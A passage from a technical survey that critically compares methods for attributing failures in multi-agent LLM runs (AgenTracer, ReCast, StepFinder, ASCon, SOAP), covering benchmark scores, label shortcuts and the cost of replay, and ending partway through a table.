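In the bus run, the label is the searcher at step 2. Blaming the coder's draft at step 4 would earn 0.07, and blaming the orchestrator at step 1 or 3 would earn 0.30. The answer "searcher, step 3" would earn 0.80 even though the orchestrator acted at step 3, because the formula has no term for whether the named agent acted at the named step.

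Partial credit is useful because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight answers get the same reward. Before training, Qwen3-8B named the exact step in only 1 to 2 percent of the coding runs in the test set. If every training run were that hard, 83 to 91 percent of the groups would contain no exact answer, and a model rewarded only for exact answers would learn nothing from those groups. But the credit for closeness covers only two or three steps, so an answer ten steps off gets practically the same reward as one fifty steps off.

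GRPO normally scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers earn 0.80 and the other six earn 0.07, the two better answers get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the better ones more likely. The formula in the paper, perhaps because of a misprint, subtracts the group's maximum instead, which would give 0 and −2.3. Training would then make the worse answers less likely without directly rewarding the better ones.

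Zhang and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. They limited how much one update could change the probability of an answer, and tightened that limit to a fifth of its starting value over the first 80 percent of training. They report no experiments that remove any of these choices or that use supervised fine-tuning on the same labels instead. The improvement could therefore come mostly from training on about 2,200 labelled runs, regardless of the reward used.

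In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on AgenTracer, later fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B without reinforcement learning. They trained it on its own attempts that a checker had accepted, and failure attribution was one of their three applications. They changed the model's prompts and tools at the same time, so their results don't show which part of AgenTracer's training mattered.

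### Scores on Who&When

On Who&When, Zhang and colleagues compared the tracer with general models that received the whole log in one prompt. They ran every model twice, once with the correct answer to the task and once without it. The second setting is more realistic because a developer debugging a new task usually doesn't have the answer. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with the answer, then without it.

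| | Qwen3-8B before training | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Claude Sonnet 4 | AgenTracer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted, agent | 42.10 / 39.50 | 43.10 / 37.93 | 51.72 / 51.72 | 56.90 / 53.44 | 51.72 / 60.35 | 56.90 / 50.00 | 69.10 / 63.82 |
| Hand-crafted, step | 1.72 / 3.45 | 3.44 / 3.44 | 9.72 / 6.90 | 13.29 / 6.90 | 8.62 / 13.79 | 17.24 / 18.97 | 20.68 / 20.68 |
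| Automated, agent | 58.73 / 60.32 | 55.55 / 59.52 | 61.11 / 57.14 | 66.67 / 65.08 | 42.86 / 36.50 | 57.93 / 51.11 | 69.62 / 63.73 |
| Automated, step | 3.97 / 5.56 | 29.52 / 21.90 | 29.52 / 25.86 | 31.32 / 29.52 | 34.13 / 32.54 | 40.65 / 38.83 | 42.86 / 37.30 |

The clearest result is AgenTracer-8B's improvement over Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. Without the answers, AgenTracer-8B found the labelled step in 59 of the 184 logs, compared with 9 for Qwen3-8B.

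Some of that improvement may have little to do with diagnosis. Picking a step at random is right 19 percent of the time on the short automated logs, but Qwen3-8B was right only 4 to 6 percent of the time and the larger Qwen3-32B about 9 percent. Because both models scored below chance, they probably made a systematic mistake, such as losing count of the turns or counting from 1 instead of 0, and training would have corrected it.

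The lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is much smaller. On the hand-crafted part, the tracer's 20.68 percent is 12 of 58 logs. Claude found 10 with the answers and 11 without, so the tracer led by two logs and one log respectively. Even if the tracer had found every step Claude found plus two more, a sign test would give p = 0.5. The 95 percent interval for 12 out of 58 runs from 12 to 33 percent. On the automated part, the tracer was ahead by about three logs of 126 with the answers and behind by about two without them.

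At step level the two models are effectively tied, which is still a good result for a model with 8 billion parameters.

The tracer did better at naming the agent at fault. With the answers shown, it was right on about 40 of the hand-crafted logs, compared with 33 for the best judges. Without the answers, it led Qwen3-Coder by only two logs, and DeepSeek-R1 was slightly ahead on the automated part, where training had added only about four logs to Qwen3-8B's score.

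The test may also have been easier for the tracer than for the judges. Zhang and colleagues correctly call the Who&When logs unseen, but some of the training runs use questions from GAIA, as do about half of the hand-crafted logs. The paper does not mention removing shared questions, so the tracer may have trained on other failed attempts at the same tasks.

### The advertised lead of 18.18 points

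According to the abstract, AgenTracer-8B outperforms models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent. In the introduction, this figure is the lead over Gemini. No difference in the table equals 18.18. On Who&When, the largest lead over Gemini is 17.38 points, for naming the agent in the hand-crafted logs with the answers shown, and the largest over Claude is 13.82 points. Two of the leads over Gemini on TracerTraj, a different test, are close to the reported figure, at 18.43 and 18.51 points.

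Zhang and colleagues repeat the 18.18 figure in the abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026. The Who&When scores in that version appear to be the same, so they don't explain the figure either. It may be left over from an earlier set of results. Most of the other differences quoted in the text match the tables, but the text says DeepSeek-R1 loses 9.21 points on mathematics runs when the answers are hidden, while the scores in the table give a loss of 11.01.

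The discrepancy is small, and the tracer's lead depends more on which judge it is compared with. Against the best judge in each row, the tracer ranges from 12.2 points ahead to 1.5 points behind.

### Numbering the steps

Changing the judge's prompt took much less work than training a tracer and gave a similar score. When Ma and colleagues repeated the prompted-judge experiment for *DoVer*, they numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the guidance the annotators had followed. On the hand-crafted part, GPT-4o's step-level accuracy rose from 6 to 24 percent, or from three or four logs to about 14, compared with 12 for AgenTracer-8B.

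The settings match fairly well. Both experiments used the hand-crafted logs, gave the model the correct answer and the whole log at once, and counted only exact steps. However, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as the general model rather than GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 found just two steps with the plain prompt, so a stronger starting point doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o's 24 percent. There is no corresponding figure for logs without the answers.

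The annotators' guidance also gave GPT-4o an advantage over the tracer, which didn't have it. The guidance describes how people chose the labels, so following it can raise agreement with those labels without making the diagnosis more useful to a developer. Ma and colleagues do not separate the effect of the guidance from that of the numbering, though they note that *Abduct, Act, Predict* also found numbering helpful.

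A difference of two logs is no evidence that the prompt beats the tracer, especially since Ma and colleagues doubted 14 of the labels. But the result does suggest the judges' scores in the AgenTracer comparison are too low. The missing test is to give Claude Sonnet 4 and the untrained Qwen3-8B numbered logs and the same guidance. If Qwen3-8B improved as much as GPT-4o did, much of the apparent benefit of training would disappear.

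More elaborate prompting can also match the tracer when the answers are hidden. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested ErrorProbe, in which an analyser diagnoses the failure and a verifier checks the diagnosis. With GPT-4o, it found the step that caused the failure in 21.84 percent of logs in the hand-crafted part and 38.62 percent in the automated part. With Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of about the tracer's size that was not trained for this task, it scored 21.84 and 39.68 percent. They tested on half of the logs, so the hand-crafted scores cover only 29 logs, and they did not compare ErrorProbe with AgenTracer.

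### Test runs labelled by the same program

The tracer's biggest leads are on the held-out part of TracerTraj. The cells again give accuracy with the answer and then without it.

| | Qwen3-8B before training | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | AgenTracer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, agent | 45.35 / 32.99 | 70.07 / 66.92 | 65.98 / 63.78 | 72.95 / 72.21 |
| Coding, step | 2.36 / 1.15 | 11.02 / 6.29 | 15.51 / 11.02 | 18.85 / 18.85 |
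| Mathematics, agent | 31.74 / 33.58 | 58.79 / 58.79 | 46.03 / 50.79 | 59.32 / 66.10 |
| Mathematics, step | 9.52 / 12.96 | 32.22 / 27.40 | 38.10 / 46.03 | 57.63 / 57.63 |
| General tasks, agent | 27.93 / 30.16 | 37.16 / 32.18 | 55.20 / 49.13 | 53.28 / 50.61 |
| General tasks, step | 13.49 / 15.31 | 18.60 / 17.04 | 30.33 / 29.80 | 36.17 / 35.55 |

On mathematics, the tracer identified the labelled step in 57.63 percent of runs, compared with 46.03 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, when neither was given the answer. On Who&When's hand-crafted logs, the tracer led by less than two points under the same condition. One likely reason for the larger lead on mathematics is that the same program labelled both the training runs and the mathematics test runs, so the tracer could score higher by learning patterns specific to that program's labels. The prompted judges were not trained on those labels, and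 the patterns are less useful on Who&When because humans labelled its logs.

The mathematics test set has 63 runs, and each of Claude's scores on it corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 63. The tracer's scores correspond exactly to 34, 35 and 39 out of 59. Zhang and colleagues apparently scored the tracer on four fewer runs, perhaps because it gave no readable answer for them. If those four count as wrong, its step-level accuracy falls to 54.0 percent, still five runs ahead of Claude. Its agent-level accuracy when it is given the answers falls to 55.6 percent, below Gemini's.

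The coding scores have a similar problem. The appendix gives the size of the test set as 147 runs, but most of the judges' scores are consistent with 127 runs and most of the tracer's with 122.

Formatting may have lowered at least one judge's score too. DeepSeek-R1 named the right agent in only 11.81 percent of coding runs, while the untrained Qwen3-8B did so in 33 to 45 percent. Since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the corrections and the planted errors for TracerTraj, its low score seems more likely to come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read than from poor diagnosis.

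More than half of the labelled runs are coding runs, but the tracer's step-level accuracy is lowest on them. It usually named the right agent but the wrong step. That could happen if most labels name the engineer, who may act several times in a run, or if many of the step labels are wrong. The paper does not report how often each agent is labelled.

### Three rounds of feedback

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the tracer's explanations help agents do better. In their worked example, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024, and wrongly answered "North". The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to an error in the coder's program at step 6. AgenTracer-8B attributed it to the web surfer, which had downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, although the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

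In the experiment, the tracer read a failed run without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers inserted its reasoning into the system's next attempt. They repeated this for three rounds with MetaGPT, OWL-Workforce and MaAS, which assembles a team of agents to suit each question. The tasks came from GAIA, HumanEval+ (short programs) and MATH-500. For comparison, GPT-4.1 supplied feedback in the style of Self-Refine and CRITIC.

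The reported gains from the tracer range from 4.8 points for OWL-Workforce on GAIA to 14.2 points for MaAS on MATH-500. With CRITIC's feedback, by contrast, MaAS's accuracy on GAIA was 4.9 points lower in the second round and 5.5 points lower in the third.

The baselines did not include a plain retry without feedback. If a system solves 60 percent of its tasks and each retry of a failed task has a 10 percent chance of succeeding by luck, retrying only the failures adds 7.6 percentage points after two retries and 10.8 after three. Both figures are within the range of the reported gains.

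Whether this applies depends on whether only failed tasks were retried, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes the tracer as reading failed runs, which suggests that only failures got another attempt. But accuracy fell under CRITIC, which could only happen if some tasks that the system had solved went wrong later. If every task started afresh in each round, plain retries would leave the average accuracy about the same, and luck would be a much weaker explanation.

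The two other kinds of feedback had the same number of rounds, which is also some evidence against luck. However, they may have made results worse. In Luan and colleagues' experiments on web tasks, general criticism rescued slightly fewer runs than unguided reruns did, although the difference could be due to chance.

The largest gain may also reflect overlap between the training and test problems. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and some of TracerTraj's training runs use problems from MATH. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they kept the MATH-500 problems out of training. A tracer that had trained on the same problem might recognise a wrong calculation without being any better at finding the cause of a new failure. OWL-Workforce and GAIA also contributed training runs, so neither end of the range comes from a wholly new combination of system and tasks.

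The experiment also doesn't show that the feedback helped by naming the right step. The researchers inserted the whole reasoning text, which may contain useful advice even when the verdict is wrong. They could have measured what the training added by testing feedback from the untrained Qwen3-8B, and how much the location matters by testing feedback about a deliberately wrong step.

### Comparisons by other researchers

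Several later papers compare their methods with AgenTracer-8B, but most seem to have copied its published scores. *GraphTracer* (2025) uses AgenTracer as its main comparison, and all methods supposedly received the same inputs. Yet its AgenTracer scores match the published ones to within rounding, except for one listed as 38.3 percent that should be 37.3. *FALAT* also lists rounded versions of the published scores, for the setting without answers, and reports step-level accuracy 8.7 points higher for its own method on the automated part. Agreement this close would be unlikely if another team had rerun the tracer with its own prompts and software.

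*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) says it takes its AgenTracer scores from AgenTracer's paper. Its predictor is a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees and takes far less compute to train than a language model. On the hand-crafted logs, the predictor was more accurate than both AgenTracer-8B and Claude Sonnet 4. But it was trained on other logs from Who&When, with their human labels, while AgenTracer was trained on data from outside Who&When, so the paper presents the result as a comparison of cost and accuracy, not as a controlled test.

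Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, tested a score that needs no training for failure attribution. It uses two versions of the same language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. For each token a in a recorded run, with s standing for everything that came before it, the score is

A(s, a) = β log [ π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

π\* is the probability that the later version gives the token, π_ref is the probability from the earlier version, and β is a positive constant. A high score means reinforcement learning made the token more likely in this situation, which suggests the token helps to complete tasks. Oh and colleagues combine the token scores within each step and identify the step with the lowest combined score as the error.

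In the bus run, the searcher's decision to open an archive page might get a low score if the later model has learned to look for current data. The method would then identify step 2 without any labelled failed runs.

On the hand-crafted part of Who&When, this score came close to AgenTracer-8B's step-level accuracy. Oh and colleagues show the tracer as a single reference line and do not state whether they ran it themselves, so the line may repeat the published figure. They also tried several ways of combining the token scores and kept the best one for each application. With only 58 logs, picking the best one could add a few correctly identified steps by luck.

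## Trained attributors since AgenTracer and the shortcuts in their tests

The datasets that followed AgenTracer's are several times larger, mainly because planting an error in a successful run takes less work than searching a failed run for its cause. The best new tracer identifies the right step nine times out of ten on tests built from planted errors, but on natural failures the new tracers are right less than half the time, and some do no better than always picking the second step.

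### Planting errors without disturbing the steps before them

Aegis (2025) plants errors in agents' runs and regenerates the runs. According to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), Aegis contains more than 9,000 runs from six agent systems, with labels for the faulty agents and for 14 kinds of error. A run can have more than one faulty agent.

Regenerating a run makes its label less reliable if the steps before the planted error also change. Suppose the bus team had found the current table and answered correctly. An experimenter then plants an error at step 4 by making the coder confuse passengers with ticket sales. If the whole run starts again, the searcher may open the archive page and download the outdated table. The run fails and the failure is attributed to the coder, but a corrected script would still use the outdated table.

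Such drift could make many labels wrong. Suppose 20 percent of regenerated prefixes contain a new fatal mistake, and half of the planted errors are fatal on their own. Of 100 runs, 20 fail because of the new mistake, and 40 of the other 80 fail because of the planted error. All 60 are labeled with the planted step as the cause, and 20 of those labels are wrong. In 10 of those 20 runs, correcting the earlier mistake would have rescued the run. In the other 10, both mistakes are fatal, so the run has no decisive error.

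Who&When Pro, from July 2026, avoids the drift by replaying the successful run exactly up to the chosen step. It then plants one error, lets the agents continue, and keeps the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 sets of tasks and 15 agent frameworks, some with a single agent and some with images or video. Each label gives the agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error. The agents can still fail for an unrelated reason after the planted step, so a single failed run leaves some of the uncertainty about the cause that affects AgenTracer's planted errors.

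The outcome of an edited run must be checked again, because it often changes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Discern*, tested this while training a monitor that predicts during a run whether it will fail. They changed an action or a tool's response in recorded runs, resumed the agents, and obtained 326 continuations with verified outcomes. Of the continuations from failed runs, 85.7 percent succeeded, so keeping the old label "failed" would have mislabelled them. That figure includes any spontaneous recoveries, so it does not measure how often the edits repaired a run. Adding the edited runs to the training data, with their new labels, raised the monitor's prediction error on unseen runs.

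Even with an exact prefix and a verified outcome, planted failures differ from natural ones in ways that probably make them easier to diagnose. They come from tasks the agents can solve, whereas natural failures come disproportionately from tasks too hard for the agents. The planted error is also usually the only serious mistake in the run. Because Who&When Pro discards every error the agents recover from, the remaining errors are likely to be crude.

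### ReCast: recognising a planted step from a model's activations

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a tracer, *ReCast*, on Who&When Pro. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, reads the record of the failed run, and ReCast works from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. ReCast never writes out a diagnosis, and the language model stays unchanged.

For each step, ReCast averages the activations over the step's text. It keeps eight of the model's 64 layers, chosen by how well each layer separates labelled steps from the others in the training runs. It also computes how far the step's activations lie from the average over successful runs. A much smaller network then reads the whole sequence of steps and gives each step t a score αₜ. Training raises the score of the labelled step t\* above the others by minimising

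L = −log [ exp(α\_t\*) / Σₜ exp(αₜ) ]

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the labelled step. Two further terms push the network's representations of labelled and unlabelled steps apart. Without them, accuracy on the original Who&When fell from 41.6 to 37.7 percent.

The small network takes the whole run as input, but it seems to gain little from later steps. When Jin and colleagues replaced it with one that scores each step separately, accuracy on Who&When fell by only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The activations for a step carry no information about the steps after it, so ReCast seems to work mostly by recognising steps that look wrong given what came before. But a step can look wrong without causing the failure, and whether it caused the failure depends on what happened next.

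Jin and colleagues split the 6,257 text-only runs in Who&When Pro into 5,006 for training and 1,251 for testing. They kept all runs of the same task on one side of the split, so the tracer could not succeed by memorizing a question. ReCast identified the planted step in 91.42 percent of the test runs. The best prompted judge, GPT-5.6 Luna reading one turn at a time, reached 63.58 percent. Qwen3.5-27B, whose activations ReCast uses, reached 60.33 percent as a judge.

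The judges' scores depended heavily on the prompt. When the same three models received the whole record at once, they scored between 21 and 33 percent, compared with 25.69 percent for picking a step at random.

ReCast's lead of 28 points is large, but it was trained on 5,006 examples of errors planted by the same procedure, while the judges were given none. A planted step may differ in style from what the agent would have written, and a language model's activations could well reflect that difference. A tracer trained on thousands of these steps might learn to detect the edit without determining whether it caused the failure.

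Position could also help an attributor guess the labelled step. The average run has 5.9 steps, and the label falls on the first step in only 7.35 percent of the test runs, so guessing among the later steps should beat guessing among all of them. Run length also indicates the type of task, since the coding runs all have three steps and the runs in simulated physical environments all have 30. Jin and colleagues' comparison includes two simple rules, which are always naming the first step and picking a step at random. A rule that learned the most common labelled position for each run length would be harder to beat.

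### StepFinder, ASCon and SOAP

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, also score steps with a small network, but they start from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each step's text and of the agent's name. Their final score adds an explicit preference for early steps:

score(t) = learned score + β · (change from the steps before) − γ · (t − 1) / (T − 1)

T is the number of steps, so the penalty grows from 0 at the first step to γ at the last. StepFinder sets γ to 0.4 for Who&When's automatically assembled teams and 0.75 for its Magentic-One logs. It scored 29.63 and 22.99 percent on the two parts, and removing the penalty lowered each score by just under three points. Favoring earlier steps makes sense if later oddities tend to result from earlier mistakes, but it would lower scores on a benchmark whose labeled errors occur late.

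StepFinder's training failures are further from real runs than those in Who&When Pro. Zhu and colleagues gave a language model a question, its correct answer and the team's configuration. The model then invented an error, wrote a failed run around it and labelled the cause of the failure. This produced 4,168 training runs. The agents apparently never executed them, so nothing confirms that the invented errors would have caused a failure.

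ASCon treats a run as a graph in which each step connects to the next. It processes links to earlier and later steps separately, because the earlier steps help show whether a step is wrong and the later ones show what it led to. It also combines each agent's steps into a description of that agent, which it uses when scoring the individual steps. Jiang and colleagues used an extended version of AgenTracer's TracerTraj data to train the model, which has fewer than 10 million parameters, to locate errors.

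SOAP, by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, needs failed runs but no labels saying where they went wrong. It represents each step by a language model's activations, collects these from a set of failed runs, and finds the directions in which they vary most. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behaviour. A step that has little in common with a chosen group of them gets a high score:

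S(t) = 1 / (q(t) + ε)

Here q(t) is the step's average squared projection onto the chosen directions, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

A crash or a failed retry may look stranger than the mistake that led to it. SOAP therefore passes some of a later step's score back to the steps it depends on:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γ · [ Σ wᵢₜ S(t) / Σ wᵢₜ ], summing over the steps t after i

The weight wᵢₜ is the share of the model's attention to earlier steps that falls on step i while it processes step t. In the bus run, the crash at step 6 might score highest at first. If the model's attention while processing step 6 falls mostly on the searcher's report of the table at step 2, step 2 receives some of that score and may overtake step 6.

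With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP named the labelled step in 47.62 percent of the logs from assembled teams and 34.48 percent of the Magentic-One logs. Passing scores back to earlier steps added 8.5 points on the assembled teams and about one point on Magentic-One. Penalising later steps instead gave 40.74 percent on the assembled teams, so the attention weights did more than favour early steps.

SOAP builds its scores without labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels to choose its settings. They chose the settings on a fifth of the logs and tested SOAP on half. For Magentic-One, they had about 12 labelled logs for choosing the layer, the attention settings and one of 210 possible groups of directions. They did not use the test logs for this, so the choice does not inflate the test results. But a developer with no labelled failures would have to find the settings some other way.

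### From planted errors to natural ones

Jin and colleagues tested ReCast, ASCon and StepFinder on both planted and natural failures. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the labelled step. "Best plain judge" is the highest score among three language models given the simple prompts from Who&When.

| | Who&When Pro (planted errors) | Who&When, assembled teams | Who&When, Magentic-One |
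|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 5.9 | 8.7 | 51.6 |
| Random step | 25.69 | 16.40 | 5.75 |
| Best plain judge | 63.58 | 32.26 | 21.26 |
| StepFinder | 69.81 | 22.85 | 18.97 |
| ASCon | 82.71 | 26.34 | 21.84 |
| ReCast | 91.42 | 45.43 | 33.33 |

All three tracers beat the judges on planted errors. On the natural failures of the assembled teams, StepFinder and ASCon fall behind the best judge, and ReCast's lead shrinks from 28 points to 13. Longer runs and doubtful labels in Who&When explain some of the lower scores, but both affect the judges too.

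ReCast's advantage nearly disappears against more elaborate prompting such as FALAT's, which reached 46.0 and 29.1 percent on the two parts of Who&When. ReCast matches FALAT on the assembled teams and gets about two more logs right on Magentic-One. This comparison has no FALAT score for Who&When Pro, so some of ReCast's 28-point lead there may also be due to weak prompts.

The 91 and 45 percent scores come from two separately trained versions of ReCast. Jin and colleagues trained the version for Who&When on ReCast-2K, which contains 1,496 natural failures and 1,044 successful runs. The scores therefore don't show how well the version trained on planted errors would diagnose natural failures.

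ReCast-2K also closely resembles Who&When. Its runs come from the same two agent systems and the same two sets of questions, and some of them used GPT-4o. Jin and colleagues report that none of the failed runs in TraceElephant, another of their tests, exactly matches a training run. But TraceElephant and the training data could still contain different attempts at the same question, and the agents may well go wrong at the same point in both.

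The labels in ReCast-2K come from model votes and manual review, not from replay. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the failed runs and picked a step as the cause of the failure. Their vote decided 1,112 of the labels, and manual review decided the other 384. ReCast may therefore have learned to imitate a vote among three strong models. The obvious baseline is the same vote on the Who&When logs, but the comparison used other models as judges.

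Jiang and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained ASCon on TracerTraj's planted and natural failures, then applied it to Who&When without further training. Its step-level accuracy fell from 63.29 percent on TracerTraj's test runs to 20.10 percent on Who&When (37 of 184 logs). StepFinder's fell from 52.66 to 19.02 percent.

The score of a language model fine-tuned on Aegis fell even more on the task of naming the faulty agents. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed agents and wrongly named ones, fell from 86.6 on Aegis's own test runs to 31.8 on Who&When. GPT-4o-mini, with only a prompt, scored 65.3 on Aegis and 49.3 on Who&When. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since Aegis allows several faulty agents per run and Who&When labels only one. A model that has learned to name several agents would wrongly name more of them on Who&When.

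ASCon was more useful as an aid to a language model. On its own, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the labelled step in 41 of the 184 Who&When logs. When Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's fault probabilities for the steps and agents to the prompt, it found 80. ASCon's first choices can't fully explain this gain, because choosing perfectly between the two methods' answers would have given at most 78, even if they had never been right on the same log. ASCon's lower-ranked candidates may have narrowed the search. The list may also have helped by numbering the steps, since numbering, together with the annotators' guidance, helped GPT-4o in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Giving the model a list of random probabilities would distinguish between these explanations.

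### When the label is nearly always the last step

A tracer can also score well by learning where in a run the labels tend to fall. In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif measured the accuracy of guesses based on position alone, using 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. Always naming the last step was right for 67, 88 and 96 percent of failures in three of the sets, all of which came from single agents built on Llama models doing τ-bench's airline and retail tasks.

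The rule does so well because most of these failures are omissions. In one run, the agent looks up a customer's details and then transfers the customer to a human without making the requested change to a reservation. No action made the goal unreachable, so Naagarajan and Streif labelled the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. Very short runs also help. In one of the airline sets, 14 of the 34 failures have only one step, so any method that names a step is right about those.

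The advantage disappears on failures where replay can confirm an irreversible mistake. On 38 such failures, the best simple position rule was right 44.2 percent of the time and random guessing 42.5 percent. Random guessing does this well only because many of the runs are very short. The interval for the position rule runs from 28.9 to 60.5 percent, so the sample is too small to rank tracers.

Omissions also make some judges look worse at diagnosis than they are. Naagarajan and Streif told one judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the label for an omission marks the point where the agent gave up. Its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent on one airline set and from 5 to 31 percent on another. Most of the apparent misdiagnosis on the first set came from the judge and the labels following different conventions about which point to name. In *ReplayRCA*, which scores repairs instead of labels, forcing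 a model to act at the last step lowered its score.

On Who&When, the last step is a poor guess, right in only 12.1 percent of the Magentic-One logs. In the logs from assembled teams, always naming the first step is right 15.9 percent of the time, but always naming the second is right about 26 percent of the time. ASCon scored 26.34 percent on those logs and StepFinder 22.85 percent after training on natural failures, so these scores are no evidence that either learned anything useful from the content of the runs. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the audit chose the second step by looking at half of the Who&When labels. ReCast and SOAP scored about 20 points above the best fixed position on both parts of the benchmark, so position alone is unlikely to explain their results.

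Naagarajan and Streif caution that the τ-bench results do not show that attribution methods lack skill, because a tracer can read every step carefully and still lose to a rule that is right 96 percent of the time. In their comparison, two prompted models scored 9 to 33 points above the best position rule at finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, where position is of little help. Six of ten published Who&When scores were clearly above those of rules that name the first, middle or last step. AgenTracer-8B clearly beat these rules on the assembled teams but not on the Magentic-One logs.

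ReCast's 91 percent is good evidence that it can find an error that Who&When Pro's procedure planted in a short run that had otherwise gone well. An experimenter could test whether it recognises the cause of a failure or only the edit, starting with natural failures in which repeated replays have confirmed the decisive step. The model that plants the errors would reword a different, harmless step in each run, and further replays would check that the rewording had not changed the chance of success. If a tracer often switched its answer to the reworded step, it would be detecting edits, and its accuracy on planted errors would be a poor guide to its accuracy on a developer's own failed runs.

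## What replay costs and how the cost can be cut

A tracer needs to read a failed run only once, but its answer is a guess until someone replays the step it names. Replaying every step would make guessing unnecessary, though the computation required would grow with the square of the run's length.

### The cost of testing every step

Suppose a failed run has T steps and the experimenter can restore any point in it free of charge. Testing step 1 means generating all T steps again, testing step 2 means generating T − 1, and testing the last step means generating one. One test of every step therefore takes

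T + (T − 1) + … + 1 = T(T + 1) / 2

new steps. With k corrected replays and k placebos at each step, the total is

2k × T(T + 1) / 2 = kT(T + 1)

or k(T + 1) times the length of the original run. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps. Testing every step of such a run with five corrected replays and five placebos takes 5 × 66 × 67 = 22,110 new steps, as many as 335 complete runs.

The formula assumes that each continuation is as long as the part of the run it replaces. A repaired run may finish sooner, while one that makes no progress may continue until it reaches the step limit. The formula also counts the corrected action as a new step, but a placebo reuses the original action, which saves 330 steps here.

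Counting steps understates how many tokens replay uses. An agent usually rereads the whole conversation before each action, so late steps use more tokens than early ones, and replays consist mostly of late steps. If the conversation grows evenly, the replays read 2k(2T + 1) / 3 times as much text as the original run, or 443 times as much in this example. A failed run in *ReplayRCA* averages 14,347 tokens as read by a diagnoser. Testing every step of a run that long would require reading about 213 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $213 for one failure, though many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

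Without snapshots, the experimenter must also rebuild the files and other outside state for each replay by re-executing the recorded actions. This adds kT(T − 1) tool actions, or 21,450 here, but no language-model calls. Re-execution takes little time in OpsWorld but much longer when the actions install packages or run a project's tests.

Five repeats can reveal only large effects. If the run succeeds about half the time, measuring the difference in success rate between correction and placebo to within ten percentage points takes about 192 replays of each kind, about 38 times as many.

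When the test redraws a step instead of correcting it, as *Causal Agent Replay* does, a placebo at step 5 is also a redraw of step 6. One set of replays can therefore serve both purposes, which halves the total to 11,055 steps. The drawback is that if a shared set happens to succeed unusually often, it makes one step look too harmful and its neighbour too harmless.

### What existing designs spend

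The table compares several designs on the same 66-step run. The suspected steps are assumed to be spread evenly, so a replay regenerates about half the run on average.

| Design | Replays | New steps | Equivalent in complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, five repeats and five placebos | 660 | 22,110 | 335 |
| DoVer: four edits, three repeats each | 12 | 402 | 6 |
| AgenTracer's search, first success at step 10 | 10 | 615 | 9 |
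| AgenTracer's search, no success | 66 | 2,211 | 34 |
| *ReplayRCA*: one diagnosis, five repeats and five placebos | 10 | 335 | 5 |
| Shapley values: 20 orders, five repeats | 6,600 | 221,100 | 3,350 |

DoVer needs few replays because a judge chooses which steps to test. On the Who&When GAIA questions, Ma and colleagues needed 297 replays for 25 failed runs. Adding placebos would double that number, but it would still be only about a twenty-eighth of the replays needed for the full test.

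The search by Zhang and colleagues saves money by stopping at the first success and replaying each correction only once, but both choices mean that a lucky replay can produce a wrong label. The search is most expensive on runs that no single correction can rescue, where it tries every step and ideally returns nothing. Each correction also requires a call to the analyser, which the table leaves out.

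Computing Shapley values takes T(T + 1) / 2 new steps per repeat for each order of the steps, the same as testing every step once. The total grows in proportion to the number of orders. *Causal Agent Replay* computes these values only on request and stops when it reaches a budget cap. For a long run, a sensible cap would leave few orders and wide confidence intervals, so the method suits a handful of suspected steps better than a whole record.

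Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, avoid the quadratic growth in compute by rerunning the failed task from the beginning each time instead of restoring it partway through. They then look for actions that tend to recur when the task fails. Software engineers use the same idea, called spectrum analysis, to rank lines of code by how often failing tests execute them. The number of reruns, such as 20, can stay the same however many steps the task takes. The method identified the responsible action in 29.35 percent of cases. But it observes which actions accompany failure without changing any of them, so a harmless action that appears mostly in failed runs would also look suspicious.

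### Restoring a sandbox in milliseconds

The formula ignores the work of restoring a saved state, which is now almost negligible for agents that work on files. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In their coding tasks, an average step changed 12.2 percent of the program's memory and about 0.005 percent of the files.

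To save the files, DeltaBox makes the current layer of changes read-only and puts an empty layer on top. To restore them, it switches to an earlier stack of layers. To save the running program, it keeps a frozen copy that shares memory with the live one until either of them changes something. DeltaBox always restores files and memory together, because a program whose memory refers to a file that no longer exists would behave differently from the original.

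| Method | Saving a checkpoint | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the files and re-executing earlier actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
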